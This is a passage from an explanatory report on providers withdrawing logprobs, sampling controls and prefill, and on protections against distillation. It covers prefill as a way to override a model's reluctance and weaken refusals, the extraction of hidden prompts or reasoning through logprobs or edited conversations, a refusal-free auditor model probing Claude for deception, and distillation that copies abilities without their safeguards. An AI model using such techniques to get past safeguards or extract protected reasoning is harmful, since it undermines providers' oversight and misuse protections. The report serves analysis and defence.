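| GPT-5.1 | Works | No logprobs, no error | Works | Works up to 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Works | No logprobs, no error | Works | Server error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Works | No logprobs, no error | Works | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Works | No logprobs, no error | Works | Server error |

Another user found that GPT-5.4 gave a logprob for the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. Later in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned all 20 alternatives, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still did not.

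These look like faults rather than a hidden policy. The error code was 500, which means something went wrong on the server. When OpenAI refuses logprobs on purpose, it returns a 400 with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The users also saw GPT-5.4 start working without any announcement. One asked OpenAI to either make the feature work for every permitted value or return a proper refusal.

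A user in the thread also noticed a change in the sampling parameter top_p. Earlier GPT-5 models had rejected every value except 0.98, but newer ones accepted others. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI now applied the customer's value or silently ignored it.

Another problem affected the main commercial use of logprobs, which is scoring confidence in classification labels. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted such a score sent GPT-5.1 the same short greeting with and without a JSON schema. The API returned nine logprobs without the schema and an empty list with it. GPT-5.2 behaved the same way in the developer's tests, but the older GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in both cases. A business using GPT-5.1 therefore couldn't get both a guaranteed label format and a probability for the label in one request.

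### What the GPT-6 models accept

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and listed the loss of effort "none", custom temperature and top_p values, and logprobs among the changes customers should prepare for. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the sampling parameters and logprobs whenever effort isn't "none", which implies that the GPT-6 models with a "none" setting (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra) still accept them at that setting. GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol as the mid-priced option a week after its release, doesn't have the setting.

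GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on November 17. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells customers to leave out temperature, top_p, logprobs and top_logprobs, and to use "low" effort where they previously used "none".

| Models | Logprobs, temperature and top_p | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| o1-preview to o4-mini; GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | No |
| gpt-5-chat-latest (users' reports) | Temperature and top_p only | Yes, at certain settings |
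| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with effort "none" | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with effort "none" | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | Not stated |

The GPT-5.2, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 guides don't mention logit bias. The general reference still lists it, without naming the models that accept it. The earlier reasoning models didn't accept logit bias, so GPT-6.2 probably doesn't either.

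OpenAI plans to shut down the models that return logprobs unconditionally, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, on January 14, 2027. After that, customers who want logprobs will mostly have to use a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, and they won't be able to use the strongest models.

GPT-6.2 also makes full-turn prefill less attractive in long conversations. The Responses API normally carries the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, but from GPT-6.2 on, it drops that reasoning if the customer edits earlier turns. OpenAI's examples of such edits include shortening a tool's result, rewriting the developer's instructions and replacing old turns with a summary, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Customers can still make these edits, but the answers may get worse and the model may use extra tokens repeating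 earlier work. OpenAI recommends adding a new message with the corrected instructions instead.

The limits still apply to customers who buy the model from another company. EvoLink, a reseller, lists temperature, top_p and logprobs as removed parameters for GPT-6 Astra. Another reseller, APIYI, tested three routes to the model. OpenAI's API and Microsoft's Azure cloud rejected a custom temperature with an error. The third route, which APIYI distinguishes from its "official" ones, accepted the setting but ignored it. A successful request is therefore weak evidence that a parameter works, and a customer has to check whether changing the value changes the output.

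### What a log-probability means after reasoning

There is a good technical reason to be careful with logprobs from a reasoning model. Before it answers a question $x$, the model writes a reasoning text $c$, and it draws that text at random, token by token. The probability that it gives answer $a$ is therefore a sum over all the reasoning texts it might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, c)$$

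A request produces only one of these texts. The logprob of the answer would be $\ln p(a \mid x, c)$ for that text, which can be very different from $\ln p(a \mid x)$.

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no and can reason in two ways. It takes the first line of reasoning 70% of the time and then says "yes" with a probability of 99%. It takes the second 30% of the time and then says "yes" with a probability of only 2%. Its overall probability of saying "yes" is

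$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.699$$

In seven requests out of ten, the API would report "yes" at 99%, and in the other three it would nearly always report "no" at 98%, so the customer would never see 70%. The reported probability mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, which it nearly always does.

The customer could estimate the overall probability by sending the question many times and averaging the reported probabilities of "yes", including the small ones when the model answers "no". Without logprobs, the customer would have to use the share of "yes" answers instead. Averaging is always at least as precise for the same number of requests, but here it only reduces the typical error after 20 requests from 10.3 percentage points to 9.9. Logprobs help more when the reasoning leaves the answer open, because the customer then learns more from each request than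 a yes or no.

Even the overall probability only measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. Rewarding a model for correct final answers, a standard way to train reasoning models, can also make it overconfident.

With effort "none", the model writes no hidden reasoning, so the sum has a single term and the logprob gives the model's actual probability of writing that token after the prompt. If the customer asks the model to write out its steps in the visible answer, as OpenAI recommends at this setting, the logprob of the conclusion again depends on the steps the model happened to write.

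### How far this explains the refusals

The argument fits OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.1 and later models, which allows logprobs exactly when there is no hidden reasoning. But it justifies a warning in the documentation better than it justifies a refusal. The probability of an answer given one line of reasoning is well defined, and some customers could use it, for instance to find cases where the model was still undecided after reasoning. OpenAI knows that logprobs can mislead, as the Ada Lovelace example in its guide shows, but it still provides them on other models.

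Protecting the hidden reasoning would be a stronger motive for refusing. OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw reasoning, and it cited competitive advantage as one reason when it introduced o1. Returning logprobs for the reasoning tokens would reveal the text. OpenAI could return them only for the visible answer, but those might still leak information about the reasoning. The reasoning comes before the answer and affects its probabilities, just as a hidden prompt does, and researchers have reconstructed hidden prompts from logprobs.

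The attack would be harder on reasoning, because the model writes new reasoning for each request, while a chatbot's hidden prompt stays the same. An attacker might get around this with the Responses API, which gives customers earlier reasoning in encrypted form to send back with the next message. The attacker could send the same encrypted reasoning with many different follow-up questions. Nobody in these discussions has demonstrated such an attack on OpenAI's models, and it is unclear how much of a long reasoning text 20 logprobs per token would reveal.

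The "none" rule doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI would have had reason to allow logprobs with reasoning off under either one. Without reasoning, the confidence problem disappears and there is nothing to hide.

The refusal on gpt-5-chat-latest is more informative because neither explanation accounts for it. That model didn't reason, so its logprobs would have been as meaningful as GPT-4o's and couldn't have exposed any reasoning. OpenAI may have wanted to prevent copying, but it left logit bias on. If the user's test is right, the model also accepted a temperature of 0, and the slower version of the 2024 attack needs only logit bias and that setting. OpenAI may also have had an engineering reason. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that the company dropped logprobs because it was already running a separate calculation to hide special tokens and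 very unlikely ones. The −9999.0 rule confirms only that OpenAI masks some values.

One error message that the forum users quote suggests that OpenAI chose to restrict access to logprobs, at least in some cases. The message is "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model", and its code is 403, which servers use when the requester lacks permission. If logprobs were simply unavailable, the server would more naturally return the 400 error.

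Temperature and logit bias need a different explanation, since customers don't learn any probabilities by setting them. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a small rise in the chance of a bad token matters more. If a higher temperature raised that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per token, the probability of at least one bad token in 10,000 would go from about 10% to 63%. Unless OpenAI applied logit bias only to the final answer, a customer who banned a word from the answer would also ban it from the reasoning, where the model might need it. OpenAI hasn't given these reasons, but they are the most natural ones, and product design probably explains the limits on these two settings more than secrecy does.

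The confidence argument probably explains why OpenAI saw little value in logprobs after reasoning. The risk of exposing its models or helping rivals copy them may explain why it refused logprobs outright. The public evidence doesn't show how much weight the company gave to each.

### Replacements for the lost confidence scores

Developers who relied on logprobs can instead ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. In April 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and runs benchmarks, studied the confidence figures that OpenAI's reasoning models gave for their own answers. The figures carried some information, since on average they were lower for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, than for a set of school mathematics problems. But o3's calibration on the school problems changed when the researchers reworded the request for a confidence figure. A business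 that sets a confidence threshold with one prompt therefore can't assume the threshold will work with another.

Scale AI, citing earlier research, notes that repeating a question and counting the answers gives better-calibrated scores, but considers this prohibitively expensive for difficult reasoning problems. Twenty repeats cost roughly twenty times as much, and the customer pays for the hidden reasoning each time.

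In October 2026 OpenAI released a more direct replacement for some uses. The Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, and returns probabilities for answers that the developer defines in advance. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), an Italian report on the beta version, describes three types of question:

- A predicate asks whether something is true. For a photo of a product with visible damage, the API might return 0.92.
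- A choice picks one option from a list. In one example, a customer complains about a double charge, and the model assigns the message to billing with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence figure of 0.93.
- A score places the input on a scale and averages the levels by their probabilities. If a fault has a 20% chance of being level 1, 50% of level 2 and 30% of level 3, its score is 2.1.

The developer can then apply thresholds to these numbers, as businesses did with logprobs. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens and output is free. OpenAI advertises answers ten times faster than through the Responses API and allows up to 400 questions in one request.

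This may well be better than logprobs for sorting messages or flagging damaged goods, because the developer doesn't have to work out which tokens make up a label. It also gives the probability and the fixed set of answers together, which the developer with the JSON schema couldn't get from GPT-5.1. It doesn't help with autocomplete or perplexity, which need a probability for every token of a text. It also doesn't show how confident a stronger model was in its own answer. A business that has GPT-6.2 Astra write an answer can ask the weaker GPT-6 Luna whether it is correct, but the resulting probability is Luna's estimate.

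## Anthropic: prefill offered, then withdrawn

Anthropic's record is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. The company appears never to have offered log-probabilities or logit bias to the public, but it recommended prefill for more than two years. In 2026 it stopped accepting partial-turn prefill on new models, then custom sampling parameters, then requests that force a tool call. It briefly explained the first change and has published much less about the other two.

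### No log-probabilities or logit bias

Developers can test Claude with OpenAI's software library by changing the web address, the key and the model name. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists how Claude's API handles each OpenAI setting. The API ignores logprobs, top_logprobs and logit_bias, and the logprobs field in the response is always empty. The 2025 version of the list, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, has the same entries for logprobs and logit_bias. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2024 to November 2026 do not record the launch or removal of log-probabilities or logit bias. Before October 2024, the 2024 extraction attack could not be used on Anthropic's models because Anthropic did not offer logit bias.

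Ignoring a setting is riskier for the customer than rejecting it, because a program that uses logit bias to ban a word will run on Claude without an error, and the word may still appear in the answers. Anthropic gives no reason for leaving the features out.

### How Anthropic promoted prefill

In Anthropic's first interface, Text Completions, the customer sent the whole conversation as one text with a label before each turn. The customer could end that text partway through Claude's turn, and Claude would continue from there. The Messages interface that replaced it let customers do the same by writing the last message in Claude's name. Anthropic explained this to developers under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth".

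The most striking evidence for prefill came from Anthropic itself. In November 2023 Gregory Kamradt tested whether Claude 2.1 could find a single sentence in a very long document of Paul Graham's essays. The sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. When Kamradt asked about the most fun thing to do there, Claude often replied that the essays didn't contain the answer. In *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, Anthropic attributed these failures to reluctance rather than poor memory. It had trained the model to avoid claims that a document didn't support, and the sentence looked out of place among essays on startups.

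Anthropic then ran the same test but began Claude's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score rose from 27% to 98%. A quotation is by far the most likely continuation of those words, and a reply that the essays don't contain the answer no longer fits. Anthropic wrote that the added sentence overrode the model's reluctance.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* cited this result and told customers that they had a "unique ability" to guide Claude this way. In January 2025 Anthropic extended prefill to requests that use tools. Its guide still recommended the method in autumn 2025, saying "a little prefilling goes a long way". By then Anthropic also noted that prefill didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

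### What the API stopped accepting

The release notes give the dates on which each control disappeared:

| Date | First model on general sale | What the API refuses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Temperature and top_p in the same request |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Partial-turn prefill |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Switching reasoning off |
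| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Forcing a tool call |

Each limit then spread unevenly to later models. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rejected forced tool calls later in September. Haiku, Anthropic's line for high-volume work, kept the old controls longest because the company didn't replace Haiku 4.5 until October 7, 2026. Haiku 5.5 added the limits on prefill and sampling parameters together, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the models that reject forced tool calls.

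The limit on sampling parameters matters most to customers who want the same answer every time. They used to set the temperature to 0. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the model then picks A in every request, but at the default temperature of 1 it picks A only about two times in three. Structured outputs can restrict the answer to permitted labels, but the model still chooses among them at random.

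When people call Opus 4.7 or a later model through OpenAI's library, a request with a temperature of 0.7 fails under this rule, but one with 1.5 succeeds because Anthropic treats any temperature above 1 as 1.

### What replaces the lost controls

Anthropic first suggests that customers who used prefill to set a format describe the format instead, because newer models follow complex schemas reliably, especially if the program retries after a failure. For classification, it suggests structured outputs or a tool with a field that accepts only the permitted labels. If Claude still occasionally adds an introduction, the customer's program can remove it. An application can retry an interrupted answer from the beginning if its users won't mind the delay. In place of the Claude 2.1 prefill, customers working with long documents can follow Anthropic's advice to ask Claude to quote the relevant passages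 before it does the task.

Most of these substitutes are instructions that the model may not follow, whereas prefill let the customer write the first words of the answer. One developer published a wrapper for Anthropic's software library that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the answer with that exact text. This saves rewriting old code but doesn't guarantee that the model will begin with that text.

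The replacements for forced tool calls have a similar gap. Anthropic tells customers to let Claude decide whether to call a tool, explain in the prompt when the tool applies, and turn on a strict mode, which makes the tool's input match its schema but doesn't ensure that Claude calls the tool. A business whose program must look up an order number before every reply therefore has to check that the call happened and try again if it didn't. Customers who forced tool calls only to get valid JSON lose nothing by switching to structured outputs.

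Nothing replaces temperature directly. Anthropic's effort setting changes how much the model reasons, which may make its answers more consistent but doesn't control how it samples each token. A customer can also send the same prompt several times and take the most common answer, but pays for every request.

### Complaints about short notice

Some developers complained that Anthropic had removed prefill without a deprecation period. The release notes do first mention the change on February 5, 2026, the day Opus 4.6 came out. But older models continued to accept prefill, so no program broke until its owner switched to a newer model. Developers can keep using prefill on an older model until Anthropic retires it, usually about two months after announcing the date. On September 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. That leaves Opus 4.5 and Haiku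 4.5 as the main generally available models that still accept prefill.

Opus 4.7 caused similar trouble. In the Devtalk forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer lists three things that break or change when a customer only swaps the model's name: the old format for setting a reasoning budget, custom sampling parameters, and the display of reasoning text, which Anthropic now hides by default. The developer found more of these problems than the launch announcement had implied.

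Anthropic warns in its migration guide that most of its software libraries still define the sampling parameters to support older models, so a program can pass its automatic checks and then fail when it sends a request. The company removed the parameters from its Python library in August 2026, four months after its API began rejecting them for Opus 4.7.

### Claude on other companies' clouds

The same limits apply when developers buy Claude through another company. A developer who moved a program from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, found that its prefill now caused an error. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply from Cursor confirms that a user's requests failed because Cursor was still sending Opus 4.7 on Bedrock a temperature setting, which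 the model no longer accepted.

Bedrock doesn't copy every restriction in Anthropic's own API. For Opus 5.5, it still accepts an older version of the computer-use tool that Anthropic's API rejects. The limits on prefill and temperature therefore seem to belong to the models, wherever a customer buys them.

A reseller can hide a limit without removing it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, tells customers that it will ignore temperature, top_p and top_k for Opus 4.7, so programs that send these settings keep running but the settings have no effect.

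### What Anthropic's own auditor can still do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, shows that the company kept partial-turn prefill in its own tests.

The relevant test is an automated audit in which one model investigates another. The auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It worked from about 770 short descriptions of possible problems and tried each three times, for roughly 2,400 investigations per model. It could write the instructions and user messages, invent tools and their results, go back and retry a conversation, and write parts of the tested model's answers. The same model also scored each transcript on more than twenty measures, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse.

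Anthropic explains in a footnote that customers can't use partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6, but the auditor still can. It claims only that the method helps draw out the model's descriptions of itself and related information. For every model tested, Anthropic also told the auditor to use partial-turn prefill less and full-turn prefill more than in past audits.

According to the same footnote, Anthropic added a note for transcripts from Opus 4.6. The note told the scoring model that people couldn't misuse Opus 4.6 this way in practice, so whatever the model did after a partial-turn prefill shouldn't count towards many of the scores. The footnote doesn't list which ones.

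This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what customers could do with Opus 4.6, because customers who can't write the start of an answer can't get behaviour that depends on it. But it makes comparisons with older models harder. Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that it judged all the models with the same auditor, scorer and instructions, but the note makes an exception for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had behaved equally badly under partial-turn prefill, Opus 4.6 could have received the better score. The difference is probably small, because the auditor used partial-turn prefill less than before.

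The exemption also depends on Anthropic keeping prefill unavailable to users. Someone who stole the model's weights could prefill its answers, and the exempted behaviour would matter again. Outside testers with only the public API can't check that behaviour, although the UK AI Security Institute has run a test with prefilled actions.

That exemption does not apply to full-turn prefill. The audit's "full-turn prefill susceptibility" measure covers concerning behaviour after the auditor has inserted harmful turns written as if by the tested model. Any customer can still write earlier turns for Claude, so a bad result would indicate a risk outside testing too.

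A second footnote in the system card calls partial-turn prefill the more powerful of the two methods. This makes sense because a partial turn leaves the model in the middle of an answer it didn't begin, whereas after a complete turn it starts a new answer and can correct or disown what came before.

Full-turn prefill would also be much harder for Anthropic to remove, because customers send the conversation history themselves and the API can't tell from plain text who wrote an earlier answer. On its newest models, however, Anthropic now checks for edits to conversations that contain Claude's reasoning, to protect against distillation.

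### Why Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic says it withdrew prefill because its models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that prefill is no longer needed for most of its uses. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since structured outputs, the main replacement, left beta on January 29, 2026, one week before Opus 4.6 came out.

But this mainly explains why most customers could manage without prefill, not what Anthropic gained by denying it to the rest. The company could have left it as an option, as it did on the older models, and "most" implies that some uses still need it. Removing it may have simplified the product, since every optional feature has to work with every new one, but Anthropic hasn't said that this was the motive.

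Concern about misuse is an obvious possible reason for the removal. Research has found that prefill weakens models' refusals of harmful requests. The scoring note in the system card depends on the link between prefill and misuse, so Anthropic had considered that link. A company worried about misuse might also remove the more powerful kind of prefill and keep the weaker kind, as Anthropic did. Still, the footnotes describe a consequence of the removal and don't give it as the reason. Anthropic also left prefill available on Opus 4.5 and other older models, so it evidently didn't consider the removal urgent. It may have judged the risk to be greater with more capable models.

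The growing use of reasoning is the other strong candidate. If the customer has already written the start of the answer, the model either reasons too late to affect it or has to justify words it didn't choose. Anthropic had already excluded prefill from extended thinking for this reason or a similar one. Opus 4.6 also introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether and how long to reason, so the API can't determine in advance whether a prefill will get in the way.

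This can't be the whole explanation either. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 4.6 reasons only when a request asks for it. Anthropic could therefore have kept its rule for earlier models, which was to accept prefill only in requests that didn't ask for reasoning. It may have been preparing customers for Fable 5, which came four months later and was the first model on general sale that always has reasoning available. Misuse and reasoning together explain the withdrawal better than the stated reason does alone, but the evidence for both is indirect.

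Reasoning probably explains more of the later limit on forced tool calls. Forcing a call resembles prefill because it fixes how the answer begins before the model has reasoned about the question. Here too, though, reasoning doesn't fully explain which models have the limit. Fable 5 always had adaptive thinking on, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the models that reject forced calls. Sonnet 5.5 rejects them even though customers can turn off the reasoning at the start of its answers.

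### Sampling parameters and the watermark

The release notes give no reason for refusing custom sampling parameters. One possible reason is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps show whether Claude wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company introduced it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026.

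Normally an arbitrary random number determines which token is picked, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Each choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage contains more of the expected choices than chance would produce.

The method depends on randomness in the model's choices, which a low temperature reduces. A fair coin toss contains one bit of randomness. In the example with A, B and C, the draw contains about 1.20 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.64 bits at 0.5. At 0 it contains none, because the model always picks A and the key cannot affect the choice.

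Anthropic confirms that the settings can interfere with the watermark. It added the watermark to Sonnet 4.6 on November 3, 2026, and the release notes warn that text may lack it if the customer changes temperature, top_p or top_k. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* repeats the warning for six older models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. The newer models carry no such warning, but this is weak evidence about the motive, since customers can't change the settings on those models.

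If the watermark was the only reason, Anthropic acted very early. Opus 4.7 began rejecting the settings in April 2026, but its text didn't carry the watermark until November. But the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, so Anthropic knew the duty was coming and may have wanted customers to stop relying on the settings before it took effect.

Answer quality is at least as plausible a reason. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99, which excludes more of the least likely tokens. According to the release notes, this was to improve answers and reduce errors with tools. Having tuned its defaults this way, Anthropic might well prefer that customers not change them, especially on models that write long reasoning.

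Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its models from copying. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that unrestricted temperature and top_k settings might leak a model's logits. But Anthropic kept those settings for another two years, so this probably wasn't its main concern. Neither copying through the logits nor the watermark explains why Anthropic ended prefill, because prefill doesn't change the random sampling of the tokens that Claude writes itself.

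## Protection against distillation: Anthropic's limits on edited conversations

Since September 2026, many customers of Anthropic's newest models can't freely edit a conversation in which Claude has already reasoned. Anthropic calls this rule preserved thinking and has explained it in much more detail than its withdrawal of prefill. It introduced the rule to protect against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is also the most common reason outsiders give for why providers hide log-probabilities, so it matters how much log-probabilities add to what a copier can learn from text alone.

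### What a student learns from probabilities

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an efficient way to transfer abilities with little loss of performance.

If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from the whole distribution at each position in a text. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's. Training then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over all positions:

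$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Someone who has only the text sees a single token $x$ at each position, which the teacher drew at random from $p$. Training then minimises $-\ln q_x$. Averaged over all the tokens the teacher might have drawn, this loss is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + H(p)$$

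The last term, the entropy, measures the randomness of the teacher's output, and the student can't change it. Both methods therefore push the student towards the same probabilities, but the text gives a noisier signal.

The example with tokens A, B and C shows the noise. Suppose the student starts with a probability of one third for each token. The table gives the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to each of the student's logits:

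| Token | Teacher's probability | Change from the whole distribution | Change if the text has A | Change if the text has B | Change if the text has C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | +0.332 | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| B | 0.245 | −0.089 | −0.333 | +0.667 | −0.333 |
| C | 0.090 | −0.243 | −0.333 | −0.333 | +0.667 |

Every training step on the whole distribution moves the student the right way, but about one in eleven steps on text raises C, the token the student already overrates the most. These errors cancel out only slowly, over many examples. A copier using sampled tokens alone would need around 820 draws at the same position to estimate C's probability to within about one percentage point, whereas one answer with logprobs gives the exact value.

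A real student needs far fewer draws than this, because it learns from millions of similar positions at once. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean measured the benefit of training on a teacher's probabilities for speech recognition in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A model trained on 3% of their data with the ordinary labels classified 44.5% of short slices of sound correctly. With the teacher's probabilities as labels, the same 3% gave 57.0%, close to the 58.9% reached by training on all the data. But the teacher had learned from the full data set, and the comparison was with the data's own labels instead of a teacher's sampled answers. The result shows that probabilities can carry a lot of extra information, but not how much they would help someone copying a chatbot.

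Commercial APIs give a copier less information than this ideal. If an API returns only 20 logprobs per position, the copier can calculate the total probability of all the other tokens but not how it is divided among them. If the API showed only A and B, and the copier rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, the student would learn 0.731 and 0.269 and never write C. If the student splits text into tokens differently from the teacher, the copier also has to convert the probabilities before using them.

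The benefit of logprobs also depends on how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 99%, as a reasoning model often does in its final answer, the text will nearly always contain that token and the logprobs add little.

### How preserved thinking works

The API returns Claude's reasoning to the developer as an encrypted "thinking block". The developer can't read it, but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can build on its earlier work. On the affected models, the API now checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If any of these have changed, the request fails with a 400 error.

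Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead. The request then succeeds, but Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, since Claude may have to write many more tokens to make up for the loss.

Some models' reasoning blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. This keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information and stops someone banned for copying a model from continuing with a new account. The API also prevents some models from reading another model's reasoning. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning. In both cases, the API drops the block without returning an error.

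| Model | Edit check on accounts opened from August 31, 2026 | Edit check on older accounts | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two customers can therefore send the same edited conversation to Opus 5.5 and get different results, depending on when they opened their accounts. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them. It then applied the check to all accounts using its strongest models.

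Anthropic says it limits edited conversations because editing earlier turns is a common way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training another model. It also considers copying a safety risk, because a copy may acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied conversations contained little about those subjects.

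### What developers have to change

Many developers edit conversations for ordinary reasons. The most common edit is probably compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary to save space. If a developer's program replaces the first 40 turns of a 50-turn coding session with a summary, any reasoning from the last ten turns follows a changed history, so the next request fails. Programs that insert reminders into earlier messages or change the list of tools partway through have the same problem.

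Anthropic offers a compaction feature, still in beta, that summarises the older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. Another beta feature lets developers add or remove tools without changing earlier turns, and they can put reminders in a new message at the end. Keeping the history unchanged also lets the API reuse more of its stored work on the conversation, which lowers cost and delay.

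Removing private data is more awkward, because a developer who deletes a password from the history must also delete every thinking block that follows the password's first appearance, so Claude loses that reasoning.

Developers can still use full-turn prefill in a limited form. They can open a conversation with sample answers written in Claude's name, because those answers are already in place when Claude first reasons. Changing the answers after that makes the check fail, so someone testing how Claude reacts to an altered conversation history can't both edit the history and keep the reasoning.

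### How well the protection works

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that copiers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The drop can't all be attributed to preserved thinking, because over the same period Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, strengthened the classifiers that detect attempts to obtain reasoning, and began charging for some of the requests those classifiers block. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the edit check alone.

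The figure also comes from the company's own measurements, which wouldn't include copiers who escape detection. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, a French report on the measures, notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long they will withstand new techniques. The company says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but some legitimate customers will still pay for answers they never receive.

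In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI reports a similar improvement. Automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 drops hidden reasoning when a customer edits earlier turns. OpenAI doesn't say in its developer guidance that this is to prevent copying, but the timing and the similarity to Anthropic's check make that a likely reason.

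### Whom the companies accuse

According to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of its R1 model. OpenAI repeated the charge in February 2026 in a letter to a US House committee. Google and Anthropic also said that month that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. Google gave its account in a threat report on adversarial distillation.

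Anthropic has published the most detailed allegations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three companies that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused seven, including some of the same ones again. The figures below are Anthropic's:

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
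| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. The September report gives no new count for MiniMax, but alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service reselling access to American models.

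These counts don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Most of the exchanges attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training.

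OpenAI's main account of 2026 describes a much smaller campaign in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports the company's figures of 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, and related activity by more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. In November it also attributed some attempts to DeepSeek.
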